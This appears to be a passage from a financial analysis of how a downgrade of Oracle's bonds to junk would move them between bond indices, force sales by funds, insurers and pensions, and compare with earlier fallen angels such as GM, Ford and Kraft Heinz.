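The combination in the bottom row could occur if Moody's cut Oracle by two notches and Fitch did not change its rating. This is quite possible, since Fitch has been the least worried of the three agencies. Investment-grade funds that follow Bloomberg would then have a reason to sell, but high-yield funds that follow ICE would have no index-related reason to buy, because ICE would still count the bonds as investment grade. Oracle would have to rely more on investors who wanted its bonds at the new price.

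ICE could also be the first to remove Oracle. Suppose S&P cut twice, to BB (12), while Moody's and Fitch each cut once, to the lowest investment-grade rating. The average would be 10.67 and ICE would classify the bonds as junk, but Bloomberg's middle rating would still be BBB-. This might well happen in a slow decline in which all the agencies moved down together.

Oracle's present ratings of 10, 9 and 9 total 28, and ICE's rounded average would become junk if the total reached 32. That would take four notches of downgrades, from any combination of agencies. Three notches would be enough for Bloomberg to class Oracle as junk, provided that one came from S&P and the other two both came from Moody's or both from Fitch. Once S&P had cut Oracle to junk, further S&P downgrades would not affect its place in Bloomberg's index, which would then depend only on Moody's and Fitch.

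### The date of an exit

If Oracle's middle rating became junk, its bonds would leave Bloomberg's investment-grade indices at the end of that month, because index providers revise their lists monthly. Bloomberg keeps two versions of each index. The "Returns Universe" is the fixed list it uses to calculate the current month's return, and the "Projected Universe" changes during the month to show what the next list will contain. Oracle's bonds would drop out of the Projected Universe first.

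ICE Data Indices rebalances its fallen-angel index on the last calendar day of the month, using information available up to the third business day before the last business day. In January 2027, for example, the last business day is Friday the 29th, so the cut-off is Tuesday the 26th. If the decisive downgrade came that Tuesday, Oracle's bonds would enter the index on January 31, but a downgrade one day later would delay their entry until February 28.

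The iBoxx indices follow a similar timetable. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *iBoxx USD Liquid Investment Grade Index Methodology* sets a cut-off three business days before the month-end rebalancing, and the new list of bonds takes effect on the first business day of the next month.

Oracle's bonds would leave Bloomberg's investment-grade index after the company received its second junk rating. If S&P cut Oracle to junk in the spring and Moody's followed in the autumn, the bonds would leave in the autumn. Investors would have between a few days and about a month to prepare after the downgrade that triggered removal from an index, and probably much longer after the first junk rating. Active managers could sell at any time, but according to Ratkowski, passive managers usually wait until the end of the month in which a bond leaves their index.

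### Oracle's weight before and after a fall

In July 2026, Oracle had $117 billion of bonds in the Bloomberg US Corporate Index, more than any other non-financial company except Amazon, The Next Web reported. In August, Bloomberg's product head ranked Oracle eighth among all issuers, with 1.3% of the index by market value, just behind Amazon's 1.4%. Oracle's share of the $7.5 trillion index would be about $98 billion.

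The July figure is higher mainly because it appears to count the bonds at face value, and many of them now trade for less. The investment consultancy bfinance estimated that about $94 billion of Oracle's bonds could leave investment-grade indices, Hedgeweek reported on November 30.

Oracle's bond sale in November would add as much as $10 billion to its debt in the investment-grade index if all six parts met the index rules. That would bring the face value of Oracle's bonds in the index to about $127 billion, less any that have since matured or come within a year of maturity, and raise its share of the index's market value to about 1.4%. Losing a company of that size would hardly change the index, in which the technology sector alone was worth $805 billion in August.

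The high-yield market is much smaller than the investment-grade market. ICE says its main US high-yield index contains more than $1.5 trillion of debt. Oracle's bonds would easily meet the size requirement for a high-yield index. Bloomberg, for instance, requires at least $300 million per bond in its broad investment-grade index but only $150 million in its US high-yield index.

**Oracle's weight if its bonds joined a $1.5 trillion high-yield index with no issuer cap**

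| How the bonds are counted | Value of Oracle's bonds | Oracle's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Market value, bfinance estimate | $94 billion | 5.9% |
| Market value, from the August index weight | $98 billion | 6.1% |
| Face value, July | $117 billion | 7.2% |
| Face value, July, plus the November bonds | $127 billion | 7.8% |

Oracle would go from just over 1% of an investment-grade index to between 6% and 8% of a junk index. The actual weights would be slightly lower than those in the table, because ICE's index contains somewhat more than $1.5 trillion of bonds. If Oracle's bonds fell in price before they moved, their weight by market value would also be lower.

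Even the lowest of these figures would be a large addition. Ratkowski calculated that downgrades of 12 companies enlarged the US high-yield market by 5.4% in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Oracle could enlarge it by about 6% on its own. Because all of that debt would come from one company, high-yield investors would have less chance to spread the risk.

### How issuer caps would limit automatic buying

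Some indices cap the weight of any one company. When a company exceeds the cap, the index provider counts only part of its debt and increases the weights of the other companies. Funds that track the index then buy less of the large company's debt than they would without the cap.

The effect would be greatest in ICE's fallen-angel index, which is small and caps each issuer at 10%. If the index's market value falls below $50 billion, ICE brings it up to $60 billion by adding bonds that were junk when issued, only from companies that already have fallen angels in the index. Suppose the other bonds were worth $60 billion when Oracle's $94 billion arrived. Without a cap, Oracle would make up 61% of the index, and a $1 billion fund tracking it would need to hold $610 million of Oracle's debt, compared with $100 million under the cap.

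Oracle's existing bonds would qualify for the fallen-angel index if they fell to junk, because they were investment grade when Oracle sold them. Any bonds it sold after becoming junk would not qualify, so funds that specialise in fallen angels would have no index-related reason to buy them.

Some versions of the broad high-yield indices have caps as well. A $10 billion fund tracking an index with a 2% cap would hold $200 million of Oracle's bonds, compared with about $590 million if the index were uncapped. If every investor in a high-yield market of about $1.6 trillion held Oracle at 2%, they would own $32 billion of its bonds, or about a third of the $94 billion. Investors who held more than the index weight, or who did not follow a high-yield index, would have to own the other $62 billion. The real shortfall would be smaller, because many investors use uncapped indices.

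Caps limit investment-grade funds' holdings before a fall to junk much less. The iBoxx USD Liquid Investment Grade Index caps each issuer at 3%, about twice Oracle's weight in the broader Bloomberg index. Unless Oracle's weight in the iBoxx index is far higher, funds that track it hold Oracle's bonds at full weight and would have all of them to sell, while funds that track capped high-yield indices would buy only part of their usual share.

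## Who would have to sell, and what it would do to prices

If Oracle fell to junk, some of its bondholders would have to sell quickly because they are not allowed to own junk bonds. Bloomberg Law's *Bond Investors Eye $93 Billion in Potential Fallen Angels* (2024) describes such managers selling at prices below those of similarly rated bonds, while investors without these limits buy quickly. Many of Oracle's other bondholders could wait for months or keep the bonds. The capital rule for life insurers, once the textbook cause of forced selling, also became milder at the junk line in 2021.

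Forced selling here means sales that a rule, an index or a capital charge requires or rewards. A manager who sells because Oracle's prospects have worsened is not a forced seller, even on the day of a downgrade.

### Index funds and active funds

Index funds have the least choice. They would have to sell Oracle's bonds once the index provider's composite rating fell to junk, whatever the manager thought of the price. They have some freedom over timing. The ECB found that 93% of index-linked bond funds hold a sample of their index rather than every bond in it. It also cited an iShares prospectus that lets the manager keep a downgraded bond until it has left the index and a sale is "possible and practicable". But once Oracle's bonds had left the index, any change in their price would pull the fund's return away from the index's, so most index funds would probably sell close to the month-end.

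Ratkowski writes that active managers can often keep bonds that have lost investment grade, but that some mandates, the written rules on what a portfolio may hold, limit how long, and others cap the share of junk. A manager who held Oracle at its index weight of about 1.4%, under a mandate that allowed 5% in junk, could keep the whole position if the portfolio contained little other junk. The pressure to sell would then come from having the portfolio's performance compared with an index that no longer included Oracle.

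Mandates also differ in which ratings count. A mandate that follows the Bloomberg rule would restrict holders only after a second agency rated Oracle junk, while one that requires investment-grade ratings from every agency would do so as soon as S&P cut Oracle again.

### Insurers and their capital charges

Research on forced selling focuses on insurers more than any other group. *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Markets* (Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad, 2009) found that US insurers held about 34% of investment-grade corporate bonds but only 8% of junk bonds. Insurers may own junk, within limits, but they must hold more capital against possible losses. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the state regulators, sets these capital charges as a percentage of each bond's value. *Life RBC C-1 factors* (Kelkar, Ng and colleagues,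 2021) lists the charges for life insurers, including the revision that took effect in 2021.

**Capital charges on bonds held by US life insurers, before tax**

| Rating | Until 2021 | Since 2021 | Capital now needed for $100 million of bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baa2 (BBB) | 1.26% | 1.52% | $1.52 million |
| Baa3 (BBB-) | 1.26% | 2.17% | $2.17 million |
| Ba1 (BB+) | 4.46% | 3.15% | $3.15 million |
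| Ba2 (BB) | 4.46% | 4.54% | $4.54 million |
| Ba3 (BB-) | 4.46% | 6.02% | $6.02 million |

Under the old table, a bond that crossed the junk line needed three and a half times as much capital as before. Under the current one, moving from Baa3 to Ba1 adds 0.98 percentage points to the capital charge, less than a third of the old increase of 3.20. The next notch down, from Ba1 to Ba2, now adds more than that. An insurer therefore has less reason to sell when Oracle becomes junk, but more reason to worry about further downgrades. The NAIC's *Life and Fraternal Risk-Based Capital Newsletter* (2025) describes no new charges for corporate bonds.

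Holding the extra capital would also cost an insurer little compared with selling its bonds at a depressed price. Take an insurer with $100 million of Oracle bonds that wants to keep four times the minimum capital. If the bonds fell from Baa3 to Ba1, it would need to hold $3.9 million more. If its shareholders expect 10% a year on that money, the cost is about $390,000 a year, or 0.4% of the position. Selling the bonds at 5% below their long-run value would cost $5 million at once. An insurer with ample capital would do better to wait, but one close to the level at which regulators step in might have to sell anyway.

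*Fallen Angels and Price Pressure* (Ambrose, Cai and Helwege, 2010) explains in a footnote which ratings count for these charges. The NAIC uses the middle rating when three agencies rate a bond and the lower one when only two do. If S&P alone cut Oracle to junk, the charge would therefore stay at 1.52%. Each state decides how closely to follow the NAIC. Most states seem to adopt its capital charges, but many disregard downgrades that come after the purchase when they apply limits on how much junk an insurer may own. An insurer in such a state would not have to sell Oracle's bonds merely because their downgrade had put it over the limit.

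Life insurers also have more freedom than property insurers to value junk bonds at what they originally paid, according to *Is Historical Cost Accounting a Panacea?* (Ellul, Jotikasthira and colleagues, 2015). A property insurer is more likely to have to report a loss when the market price drops, so it gains less by holding on to the bonds. Its claims are also harder to predict. In the 2009 study, property insurers were 2.6 percentage points more likely than life insurers to sell within about six weeks of a downgrade to junk, a large difference given that the average probability was 7.1%.

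### Pension portfolios

Pension plans mostly invest through managers, so the managers' mandates are again the binding rules, and these can be active or passive. Pension money differs in that it moves slowly between categories. A plan's trustees might put 32% of its assets into investment-grade bonds and 8% into junk, then leave those targets alone for years. Ratkowski points out that when a large company falls to junk, the junk target ought to rise a little to reflect the bigger market, but rarely does so quickly. If Oracle enlarged the high-yield market by about 6%, a plan with a 10% high-yield allocation would need to raise it to about 10.6% to take its share. Otherwise, its investment-grade manager could be selling Oracle while its high-yield manager had no new money to buy it.

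Company pension plans in the US hold far more investment-grade debt than junk because of how they value their liabilities, so they are more likely to sell. Public plans and endowments tend to have larger high-yield allocations and could buy or sell. Brad Briner, the North Carolina treasurer, who chairs the authority that invests the state's retirement funds, told Ranganathan that Oracle's bondholders "get the downside risks" without as much of the upside. A fund that takes this view might sell for that reason alone, without being forced to.

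### How researchers tell forced sales from bad news

A bond's price can fall around a downgrade for three reasons. Bad news about the company may have lowered what the bond is worth. Investors who expect a downgrade may sell early. Or holders may sell afterwards because their rules require it, pushing the price below what the bond is worth until other buyers arrive. The usual account describes only this forced selling, which can't be distinguished from the other two causes on a price chart.

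If forced selling lowers a bond's price, the price should recover once enough buyers arrive, whereas a drop caused by bad news should be permanent. Ellul and colleagues tested for this recovery. They also compared bonds cut to junk with bonds cut only to BBB-, as S&P did to Oracle's in July. The bonds cut to BBB- had bad news too, but their owners faced no new rule.

Ambrose and colleagues used the share price instead. If a company's shares hardly move when an agency cuts its rating to junk, investors probably learned nothing new from the downgrade, and any fall in its bond prices is more likely to come from selling. The ECB compared bonds with credit default swaps (CDS), contracts that insure against a borrower's default. Bad news about the borrower lowers the bond's price and raises the cost of the insurance. An insurance company that sells its bonds directly affects only the bond price,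 so a widening gap between bond and CDS pricing suggests that the bond has become hard to sell.

Choi, Hoseinzade and Shin (2020), in *Corporate bond mutual funds and asset fire sales*, compared bonds of the same company at the same time, some held by funds whose investors were withdrawing money and others not, so that news about the company would affect both groups. They found little sign that withdrawals depressed prices, and attributed this to how funds manage their cash and easily sold assets. The study covered withdrawals rather than downgrades, so it bears on Oracle only indirectly, but it suggests that bond funds can sell under pressure without moving prices much.

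### What the studies found

Ellul and colleagues used records of insurers' trades to examine 1,179 bonds that fell to junk between 2001 and 2005. They removed the price changes that interest rates, credit spreads and the stock market would explain. The median bond had lost about 10% by two weeks before the downgrade and stayed near that level until four weeks after it, then recovered to a loss of about 2% by week 20. Bonds cut to BBB- lost about 3.5% to 3.9% and did not recover. The gap between the two groups reached about 8 percentage points around the downgrade and had closed by about week 14.

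The link with insurers' capital is the strongest part of this study. In the five weeks after a downgrade, bonds held mainly by insurers with thin capital fell 14.1%, compared with 7.9% for bonds held mainly by better capitalised insurers. Large sales that didn't follow a downgrade produced no comparable drop. In the published version, *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Market*, Ellul and colleagues add that the effects appear larger when insurers are in distress and other buyers are short of capital.

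Yet insurers kept most of their holdings. Their share of the median bond fell from 34% of the issue to 31% before the downgrade, then to 23% over the next two quarters, so they sold about a quarter of what they had left. The timing of the price fall also casts doubt on the forced-selling explanation. Insurers' net sales peaked in the week of the downgrade, two weeks after the price reached its low. Traders who expected the sales may have marked the bonds down in advance, or the market may have overreacted to bad news and then corrected itself.

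Ambrose and colleagues reached a much milder conclusion from data for 1995 to 2008. Each month after a downgrade, insurers sold almost four times as much of a fallen angel as of a typical low-rated bond. But when a company's shares had not reacted to the downgrade, its bonds returned only 1.30% less than the market over a window of up to two weeks on either side, a difference small enough to be chance. When the shares had dropped, the bonds did 11.69% worse than the market. Selling took place in both groups, so news must explain most of the gap.

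That estimate rests on only 67 firms that had no news and whose bonds traded both before and after the downgrade, and a stricter version of the test used only 44. A sample that small could miss a moderate effect. The no-news downgrades were also late and predictable, so dealers had time to find buyers.

The ECB's evidence from November 2020 lies between the two. Funds reduced a bond's weight in their portfolios around its fall to junk but not around other downgrades, which suggests that the junk line does change their behaviour. Part of the reduction could reflect lower prices, since a bond's weight falls with its value. The pricing gap between bonds and CDS showed no general loss of liquidity after downgrades, except those made during the pandemic. CDS prices rose before an agency first cut a company to junk, moved little immediately afterwards and partly fell back once the company had lost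 its last investment-grade rating.

### Why the results differ

The two American teams disagree partly because they date a bond's fall to junk differently. Ellul and colleagues date it from the first cut to junk by Moody's or S&P, while Ambrose and colleagues, in their main test, date it from the loss of the last investment-grade rating. If S&P cut Oracle to junk in the spring, Moody's in the summer and Fitch in the autumn, Ellul and colleagues would look for price pressure in the spring, and Ambrose and colleagues would look for it in the autumn. Bloomberg's index rule and the insurers' capital charge would take effect in the summer.

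They also measure price changes over different periods. In the 2009 study, prices hit their low before the downgrade, so comparing prices from just before and just after it would have shown almost no change in the same bonds. The 1.30% figure is therefore good evidence that prices do not collapse at the last downgrade, but weaker evidence that anticipated selling did no harm earlier.

Researchers also disagree about why bond prices recover. Ambrose and colleagues attributed the rebounds mainly to news about the companies. When a company survives a crisis, its bonds often rise, regardless of who was selling them when prices were lowest.

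The milder result seems to fit Oracle better, provided the downgrades come slowly. Analysts have discussed a fall to junk since the summer, so it would surprise few dealers. A second junk rating would probably come months after the first, and insurers now face a smaller penalty when a bond falls to junk. The harsher result would fit better if OpenAI failed suddenly, which could lead several agencies to downgrade Oracle within weeks and frighten the investors who would otherwise buy its bonds.

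### The fall that has already happened

Much of the price decline that normally precedes a fall to junk has already happened. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026) reported in February that Oracle's debt had traded like junk for weeks. In July its ten-year bonds yielded about 6.5%, near the range for BB-rated companies, according to The Next Web. By August Oracle's bonds yielded between 7% and 8%, and in September *Oracle-Aktie* (Nix, 2026) reported a yield above 8%.

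*Exorbitant Privilege?* (Acharya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2021) found that weak BBB-rated companies had for years borrowed more cheaply than sounder companies with the same rating, because insurers and other investment-grade buyers competed for their bonds. A company with that advantage has a lot to lose when those buyers leave. Oracle's bonds no longer seem to have it, which is unusual for a company on the edge of junk, so their prices have less far to fall for that reason.

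Investors whose rules restrict junk holdings may still own many Oracle bonds, despite the low prices. Every bond that a worried fund sold went to another buyer, who may have to follow the same rules. Oracle has also kept issuing bonds. Its $25 billion sale in February drew record demand, and buyers took those bonds as investment-grade debt. Index funds would still hold Oracle's bonds at their full index weight on the day of a second junk rating.

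### Who would buy

High-yield funds are the obvious buyers, but many of them limit how much of one company's debt they can hold, and they would have to sell other holdings or attract new money to make room. Crossover funds, which can hold both investment-grade and junk debt, have more freedom. They could buy before the index funds sold, or keep the bonds they already owned.

Specialised fallen-angel funds could buy only a limited amount of Oracle's debt. If the other bonds in ICE's fallen-angel index were worth $60 billion and Oracle reached the index's 10% cap, the index would include about $6.7 billion of Oracle's bonds. The funds that track the index would hold only a fraction of that amount.

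Hedge funds face few limits on what they hold and can act within hours, but they would want a discount. In the 2009 study, an investor who bought in the five weeks after the downgrade and sold about 15 weeks later earned a median 6% more than market movements would account for. The more buyers prepare for a downgrade in the hope of such a gain, the smaller it becomes. Insurers with plenty of capital may compete for it too. Ellul and colleagues found that insurers' purchases rose in the same week as their sales, and suggest that some of the less constrained insurers were looking for bargains.

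These buyers may not absorb Oracle's bonds easily, mainly because there are so many of them. About $42 billion of US corporate bonds fell to junk in roughly the first ten months of 2025, and $6 billion in all of 2024, according to Barclays figures in Bloomberg Law's *More Bonds Are Being Cut to Junk* (2025). Oracle alone could add as much as $127 billion at face value, about three times the 2025 figure.

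### How much Oracle debt investors might have to sell

A rough estimate of forced sales is the value of Oracle's outstanding bonds times the share held by investors whose rules limit junk debt, minus what those rules let them keep. The table starts from $127 billion of bonds at face value, assumes a second agency has just cut Oracle to junk, and covers the following six months.

Only the insurers' row is based on research. Its high case uses their 34% share of investment-grade bonds and assumes they sell a quarter of their holdings, close to what Ellul and colleagues observed. The low case assumes that some insurers have already sold their Oracle bonds and that the rest sell only a tenth because the capital charge is milder. No public register lists every owner of a US company's bonds, so the other shares are guesses with wide ranges. "Pension portfolios" covers only money that plans hold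 directly or in separate accounts, so that pension money invested through funds isn't counted twice.

**Possible forced sales of Oracle's bonds in the six months after a second junk rating**

| Holder | Share of bonds held (low to high) | Part of holding sold (low to high) | Sales, low case | Sales, high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index funds | 5% to 10% | 100% | $6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |
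| Active investment-grade funds | 10% to 20% | 25% to 75% | $3.2 billion | $19.1 billion |
| Insurers | 25% to 34% | 10% to 25% | $3.2 billion | $10.8 billion |
| Pension portfolios | 5% to 10% | 25% to 75% | $1.6 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Total (rounded) | 45% to 74% | | $14 billion | $52 billion |

Forced sales would therefore come to between 11% and 41% of the bonds, much less than the total that would leave the investment-grade indices. Active funds account for the largest part of the difference between the two estimates, because their managers have the most discretion. Insurers would still own about $30 billion in either case, which would offset a good part of the shortfall in demand from high-yield investors caused by issuer caps.

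If S&P were the only agency to cut Oracle to junk, the sales would be far smaller. Suppose active funds and pension portfolios held 30% of the bonds, as in the high case, and one in ten of them had a mandate that excluded bonds with even one junk rating. If those investors sold all their Oracle bonds, the sales would total about $3.8 billion.

Assuming Oracle's bonds change hands once a year on average, about $510 million of them trade each day. Forced sales would equal 28 days of normal trading in the low case and 103 days in the high case. Over six months, they would amount to between 23% and 82% of normal volume. If the bonds traded twice as often, those percentages would halve. Dealers could probably handle the low case without much trouble. In the high case they would need buyers who don't usually trade Oracle's debt, and those buyers could ask for a discount.

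The index funds' sales would be harder to spread out. They would equal 12 to 25 days of trading, and much of the selling would come around a single month-end. Everyone in the market would know the date, which would give dealers time to line up buyers but also let traders sell first and buy back later at a lower price.

The studies suggest roughly what sellers might lose, though they cover far smaller bonds. At a discount of 1.3%, holders who sold $14 billion would lose about $190 million. At 8%, the widest gap in the 2009 study, holders who sold $52 billion would lose about $4.2 billion. Investors would bear those losses, and the discount would hurt Oracle only if it had to sell new bonds while the discount lasted.

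## What happened to earlier large fallen angels

Several very large borrowers have lost their investment-grade ratings since 2005, and all of them could still borrow afterwards. Kraft Heinz did so easily in 2020, while Ford had to pledge its factories as collateral in 2006. How easily each company could borrow depended mostly on how badly it needed cash, which is unfavorable for Oracle because it needs a lot.

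### General Motors and Ford in 2005

On May 5, 2005, S&P cut General Motors (GM) by two notches to BB and Ford by one notch to BB+. GM had about $300 billion of debt at the end of 2004 and Ford about $151 billion, according to The New York Sun's *S&P Cuts Debt Ratings of General Motors, Ford to Junk Status*. Most of this debt belonged to their finance companies, General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC) and Ford Motor Credit, which borrowed to lend to car buyers and dealers.

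Most of the damage to GM's credit came before the downgrade. When GM warned of weak earnings on March 16, the annual cost of insuring its debt with CDS rose by about 90 basis points to 473, according to *Overview*, a Bank for International Settlements market review (Packer and Wooldridge, 2005). The cost rose by another 400 basis points over the following month. On the day of the downgrade, it rose from 790 to about 865. Oracle's CDS cost about 300 basis points on November 12, 2026, according to Dubitsky, so traders were far less worried about Oracle than they had been about GM.

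Fitch lowered GM to BB+ on May 24 (*Fitch Downgrades GM & GMAC to 'BB+'; Outlook Remains Negative*, 2005). In late August, Moody's cut both GM and Ford to junk, becoming the last of the three agencies to rate GM junk (Popely and Mateja, 2005). Moody's had rated Ford Baa1, three notches above junk, on the day of S&P's downgrade less than four months earlier. Moody's rates Oracle one notch lower than it rated Ford that day.

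Bond markets stayed orderly, and Packer and Wooldridge give three reasons. Investors had expected the downgrades for so long that the carmakers' bonds had traded more like junk than like other BBB debt since mid-2003. The rating agencies disagreed, which kept Ford in some investment-grade indices. Many fund managers had also stopped following the standard indices closely. The first two reasons would probably apply to Oracle as well.

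The damage was greater in derivatives markets. GM's shares jumped 18% on May 4, when the investor Kirk Kerkorian offered to buy a large stake, and its bonds fell the next day because of the downgrade. Some hedge funds had bought GM's convertible bonds and bet against its shares, so they lost on both. Oracle's fall to junk could cause similar losses because, according to a television interview posted on Dailymotion, traders have used its credit default swaps to hedge against an AI bubble.

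Ford Credit returned to the bond market in early June, selling $1.5 billion of three-year notes at a spread of 330 basis points. The spread on its existing 2008 notes had peaked at 514 basis points in mid-May before falling to about 320, according to a Financial Times report quoted in *Ford Drive By* (2005). More than 140 investors bought the new notes (Bartholomew and Stein, *Top 250 2005*, 2005). DaimlerChrysler, which was still investment grade, had recently sold notes due in 2010 at a spread of 130 basis points. But Moody's and Fitch still rated Ford investment grade in June, so the sale is better evidence about a split rating than about a full fall to junk.

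Long bonds did much worse. Investment Executive reported that GM's bonds due in 2033 traded at about 75% of face value after the downgrade and yielded 11.34%, nearly 700 basis points more than Treasuries. A Ford bond due in 2046 traded at 68.5% of face value. The prices of long bonds react more to changes in yield, and Oracle has debt that matures as late as 2066.

A large cash reserve gave GM time but did not save it. Before the downgrade, S&P analyst Scott Sprinzen said junk status would not cause GM liquidity problems, because it had nearly $20 billion in cash and another $10 billion of available credit, according to Global Finance's *High-yield Market Gets Ready To Embrace Falling Auto Angels*. GM did avoid liquidity problems for the next few years, but it lost $10.6 billion in 2005, and S&P lowered its rating again, to B, that December.

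GMAC had more immediate trouble, because a finance company earns the difference between what it pays to borrow and what it charges its customers. Downgrades had limited its unsecured borrowing and pushed it towards loans backed by its assets, according to the *General Motors Acceptance Corp Annual Report*. Profit from its financing business, before a write-down, fell by $412 million to $1.06 billion in 2005, mainly because borrowing cost more and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates had narrowed. GM then agreed to sell 51% of GMAC to Cerberus, an investment firm, in a deal that would bring in $10 billion at closing (DBRS, 2006).

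GM went bankrupt in 2009 and needed a $51 billion federal bailout. Falling sales, retiree health costs and the financial crisis explain the bankruptcy better than the junk rating does. Moody's restored GM to investment grade in September 2013, more than eight years after it fell to junk, and S&P followed a year later.

Ford avoided bankruptcy by borrowing before the financial crisis. In 2006 it raised $23.5 billion, pledging most of its US assets as security, including its factories and the blue oval logo. The package included $5 billion of unsecured convertible debt, according to WardsAuto's *Ford regains control of Blue Oval*. Ford got the assets back in May 2012, when Moody's followed Fitch in restoring it to investment grade after about seven years as junk.

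### Kraft Heinz and Ford in 2020

S&P and Fitch cut Kraft Heinz to BB+ on February 14, 2020, while Moody's kept it at Baa3. Because two of the three agencies now rated the company junk, investors had only two weeks before its bonds dropped out of Bloomberg's investment-grade index. Kraft Heinz had about $31.2 billion in total debt, according to Wolf Street's *The Companies with the Most Debt in America*.

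Kraft Heinz had a lot of debt but did not need to borrow to operate. Its free cash flow of $2.8 billion in 2019 was enough to cover its dividend. In May 2020 it set out to borrow $1.5 billion, mainly to refinance older debt, and investors bought $3.5 billion of notes. The notes due in 2031 paid 4.25%, about 360 basis points above the ten-year Treasury yield. S&P restored the company to investment grade in 2022, two years after its downgrade to junk.

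Ford's second fall to junk was slower. Moody's downgraded it in September 2019, S&P on March 25, 2020, and Fitch in May. About $36 billion of its bonds left the investment-grade indices after S&P's decision. Ford had closed factories because of the pandemic and drawn $15.4 billion from its credit lines. In April it borrowed another $8 billion, paying 8.5% for three years, 9% for five and 9.625% for ten. The ten-year spread was about 900 basis points, two and a half times what Kraft Heinz paid a few weeks later. Ford regained investment grade in autumn 2023, first at Fitch and then at S&P.

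The pandemic makes it almost impossible to measure how much the downgrades cost either company. The average US high-yield spread rose from about 360 basis points in mid-February to nearly 1,100 on March 23, so Ford would have paid far more to borrow even if its rating had not changed. Kraft Heinz benefited because people ate more packaged food at home.

The Federal Reserve then brought borrowing costs back down. It announced on March 23 that it would buy investment-grade corporate bonds, and on April 9 it extended the programme to companies that had lost their investment-grade rating after March 22. Ford qualified, and sold its new bonds on April 17. Kraft Heinz had been downgraded too early to qualify, but it benefited from the general recovery.

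According to the investment manager Western Asset (2020), the two companies became the largest and sixth-largest issuers in the high-yield market. Ramos (2020), republishing the same analysis, reports that $90 billion of fallen-angel bonds entered Bloomberg's high-yield indices on April 1. That is close to bfinance's $94 billion estimate for Oracle. Dealers had little capacity to hold the bonds, and most high-yield managers lacked the cash to buy their full index share. Those managers then missed the recovery in price.

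The high-yield market can therefore absorb $90 billion at once, but the 2020 case doesn't prove that it could do so without help. That debt also came from several companies, so a fund with a limit on each issuer could buy more of it than of Oracle's.

### Warner Bros. Discovery in 2025

Warner Bros. Discovery, the film and television company, fell to junk in a much calmer market. Treasury & Risk's *Credit markets face risk of a $60 billion wave of fallen angels* (November 2024) had named it as a candidate for junk. S&P cut it to BB+ in May 2025, and Moody's and Fitch followed in June, after it announced a plan to split into two companies. It had about $38 billion of debt.

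Its next large borrowing was a $17.5 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that a company expects to replace with longer-term debt. It used the money to buy back its own bonds, many of them for less than face value, and recorded a gain of about $3 billion. The low bond prices hurt its bondholders but helped the company, which had generated $4.4 billion of free cash flow in 2024. Oracle could profit the same way only if it had money left after paying for construction.

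The case is hard to interpret because bondholders were reacting to the planned split as well as to the ratings, and takeover bids later complicated it further. Warner Bros. Discovery was still rated junk at the end of 2025. Its later rating depends partly on the Ellison family. Dubitsky describes Larry Ellison's pledge to support the merger with Skydance as a promise to the rating agencies to protect the combined company's rating.

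### Boeing, which sold shares and kept its rating

Boeing came closer to junk than Oracle is now. In autumn 2024 all three agencies gave it the lowest investment-grade rating, S&P and Moody's were considering a downgrade, and a strike had stopped most of its aircraft production. It owed about $58 billion, and its free cash flow for the year was -$14.3 billion.

In late October Boeing sold about $24 billion of ordinary shares and convertible preferred stock, and the strike ended in early November. No agency had cut Boeing to junk by the end of 2025, and its cash deficit that year was only about $1.9 billion.

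The share sale was only part of the reason Boeing kept its rating. Boeing's largest problem ended within days of the sale, and production then recovered. Boeing has only one large competitor, Airbus, and its customers wait years for aircraft, so investors could reasonably expect its cash flow to recover.

Oracle's equity plan in February 2026 reassured bondholders in much the same way. But Boeing's share sale raised the equivalent of about 41% of its debt, and Oracle would have to sell nearly $60 billion of shares to match that. Oracle also promised investors in late October that it would cap new fundraising through 2030, and it reached the cap within days, according to *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit* (Ehsan, 2026). If construction costs more than planned, a Boeing-style share sale would break that promise.

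### Whether Oracle would be the largest fallen angel ever

Dubitsky has argued since December 2025 that Oracle could become the largest fallen angel in history. It could be the largest measured by bonds in the main indices, but not by total debt. The table uses Oracle's reported debt plus the $10 billion of bonds it offered in November. US consumer prices have risen by about 70% since May 2005.

**Oracle and the carmakers by four measures of size**

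| Measure | GM | GM and Ford together | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total debt, in dollars of the time | $300 billion | $451 billion | $140 billion |
| Total debt, in 2026 dollars | $510 billion | $767 billion | $140 billion |
| Index bonds, in dollars of the time | $39 billion | Nearly $90 billion | $117 billion to $127 billion |
| Index bonds, in 2026 dollars | $66 billion | About $153 billion | $117 billion to $127 billion |

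Measured by index bonds, Oracle would be the largest single company to fall to junk, even after adjusting for inflation, though it would be smaller in real terms than the two carmakers combined. *Credit downgrades* (Brown) gives the carmakers' combined figure. GM's figure is estimated from a New York Sun report that GM bonds would make up 6.6% of a high-yield index worth $591.6 billion.

The amount of a company's bonds in the index is a better measure than its total debt of how much investors might have to sell. GM's total debt overstates that amount because much of GMAC's borrowing was in loans and asset-backed securities that index funds did not own.

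Oracle would likely make up 6% to 8% of an uncapped high-yield index, similar to GM's weight. Packer and Wooldridge thought GM and Ford could eventually make up as much as 15% of the global high-yield market. An estimate in the Dailymotion interview put Oracle's share at about 10%, but reaching that share would mean adding about $167 billion of Oracle bonds to a $1.5 trillion market, which is more than the company's entire debt. Even so, Insight Investment's *Don't sleep on fallen angels* (2026) puts a normal year's downgrades to junk at $40 billion to $50 billion, and Oracle alone would equal between two and three such years.

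### Which lessons apply to Oracle

**Oracle and six earlier cases**

| Company | Total debt | Free cash flow | Need for new money | Time between first and second junk ratings | Time as junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM, 2005 | $300 billion, mostly GMAC's | Negative | High; sold control of GMAC | 19 days | More than 8 years, including bankruptcy |
| Ford, 2005 | $151 billion, mostly Ford Credit's | -$17 billion expected over 2007 to 2009 | High; borrowed against its factories | Almost 4 months | About 7 years |
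| Kraft Heinz, 2020 | $31 billion | $2.8 billion (2019) | Low | None | About 2 years |
| Ford, 2020 | $155 billion, mostly Ford Credit's | $2.8 billion (2019) | High while factories were closed | More than 6 months | About 3.5 years |
| Warner Bros. Discovery, 2025 | $38 billion | $4.4 billion (2024) | Low; mainly refinancing | A few weeks | Still junk at the end of 2025 |
| Boeing, 2024 | $58 billion | -$14.3 billion (2024) | High for about a year | No junk rating | None |
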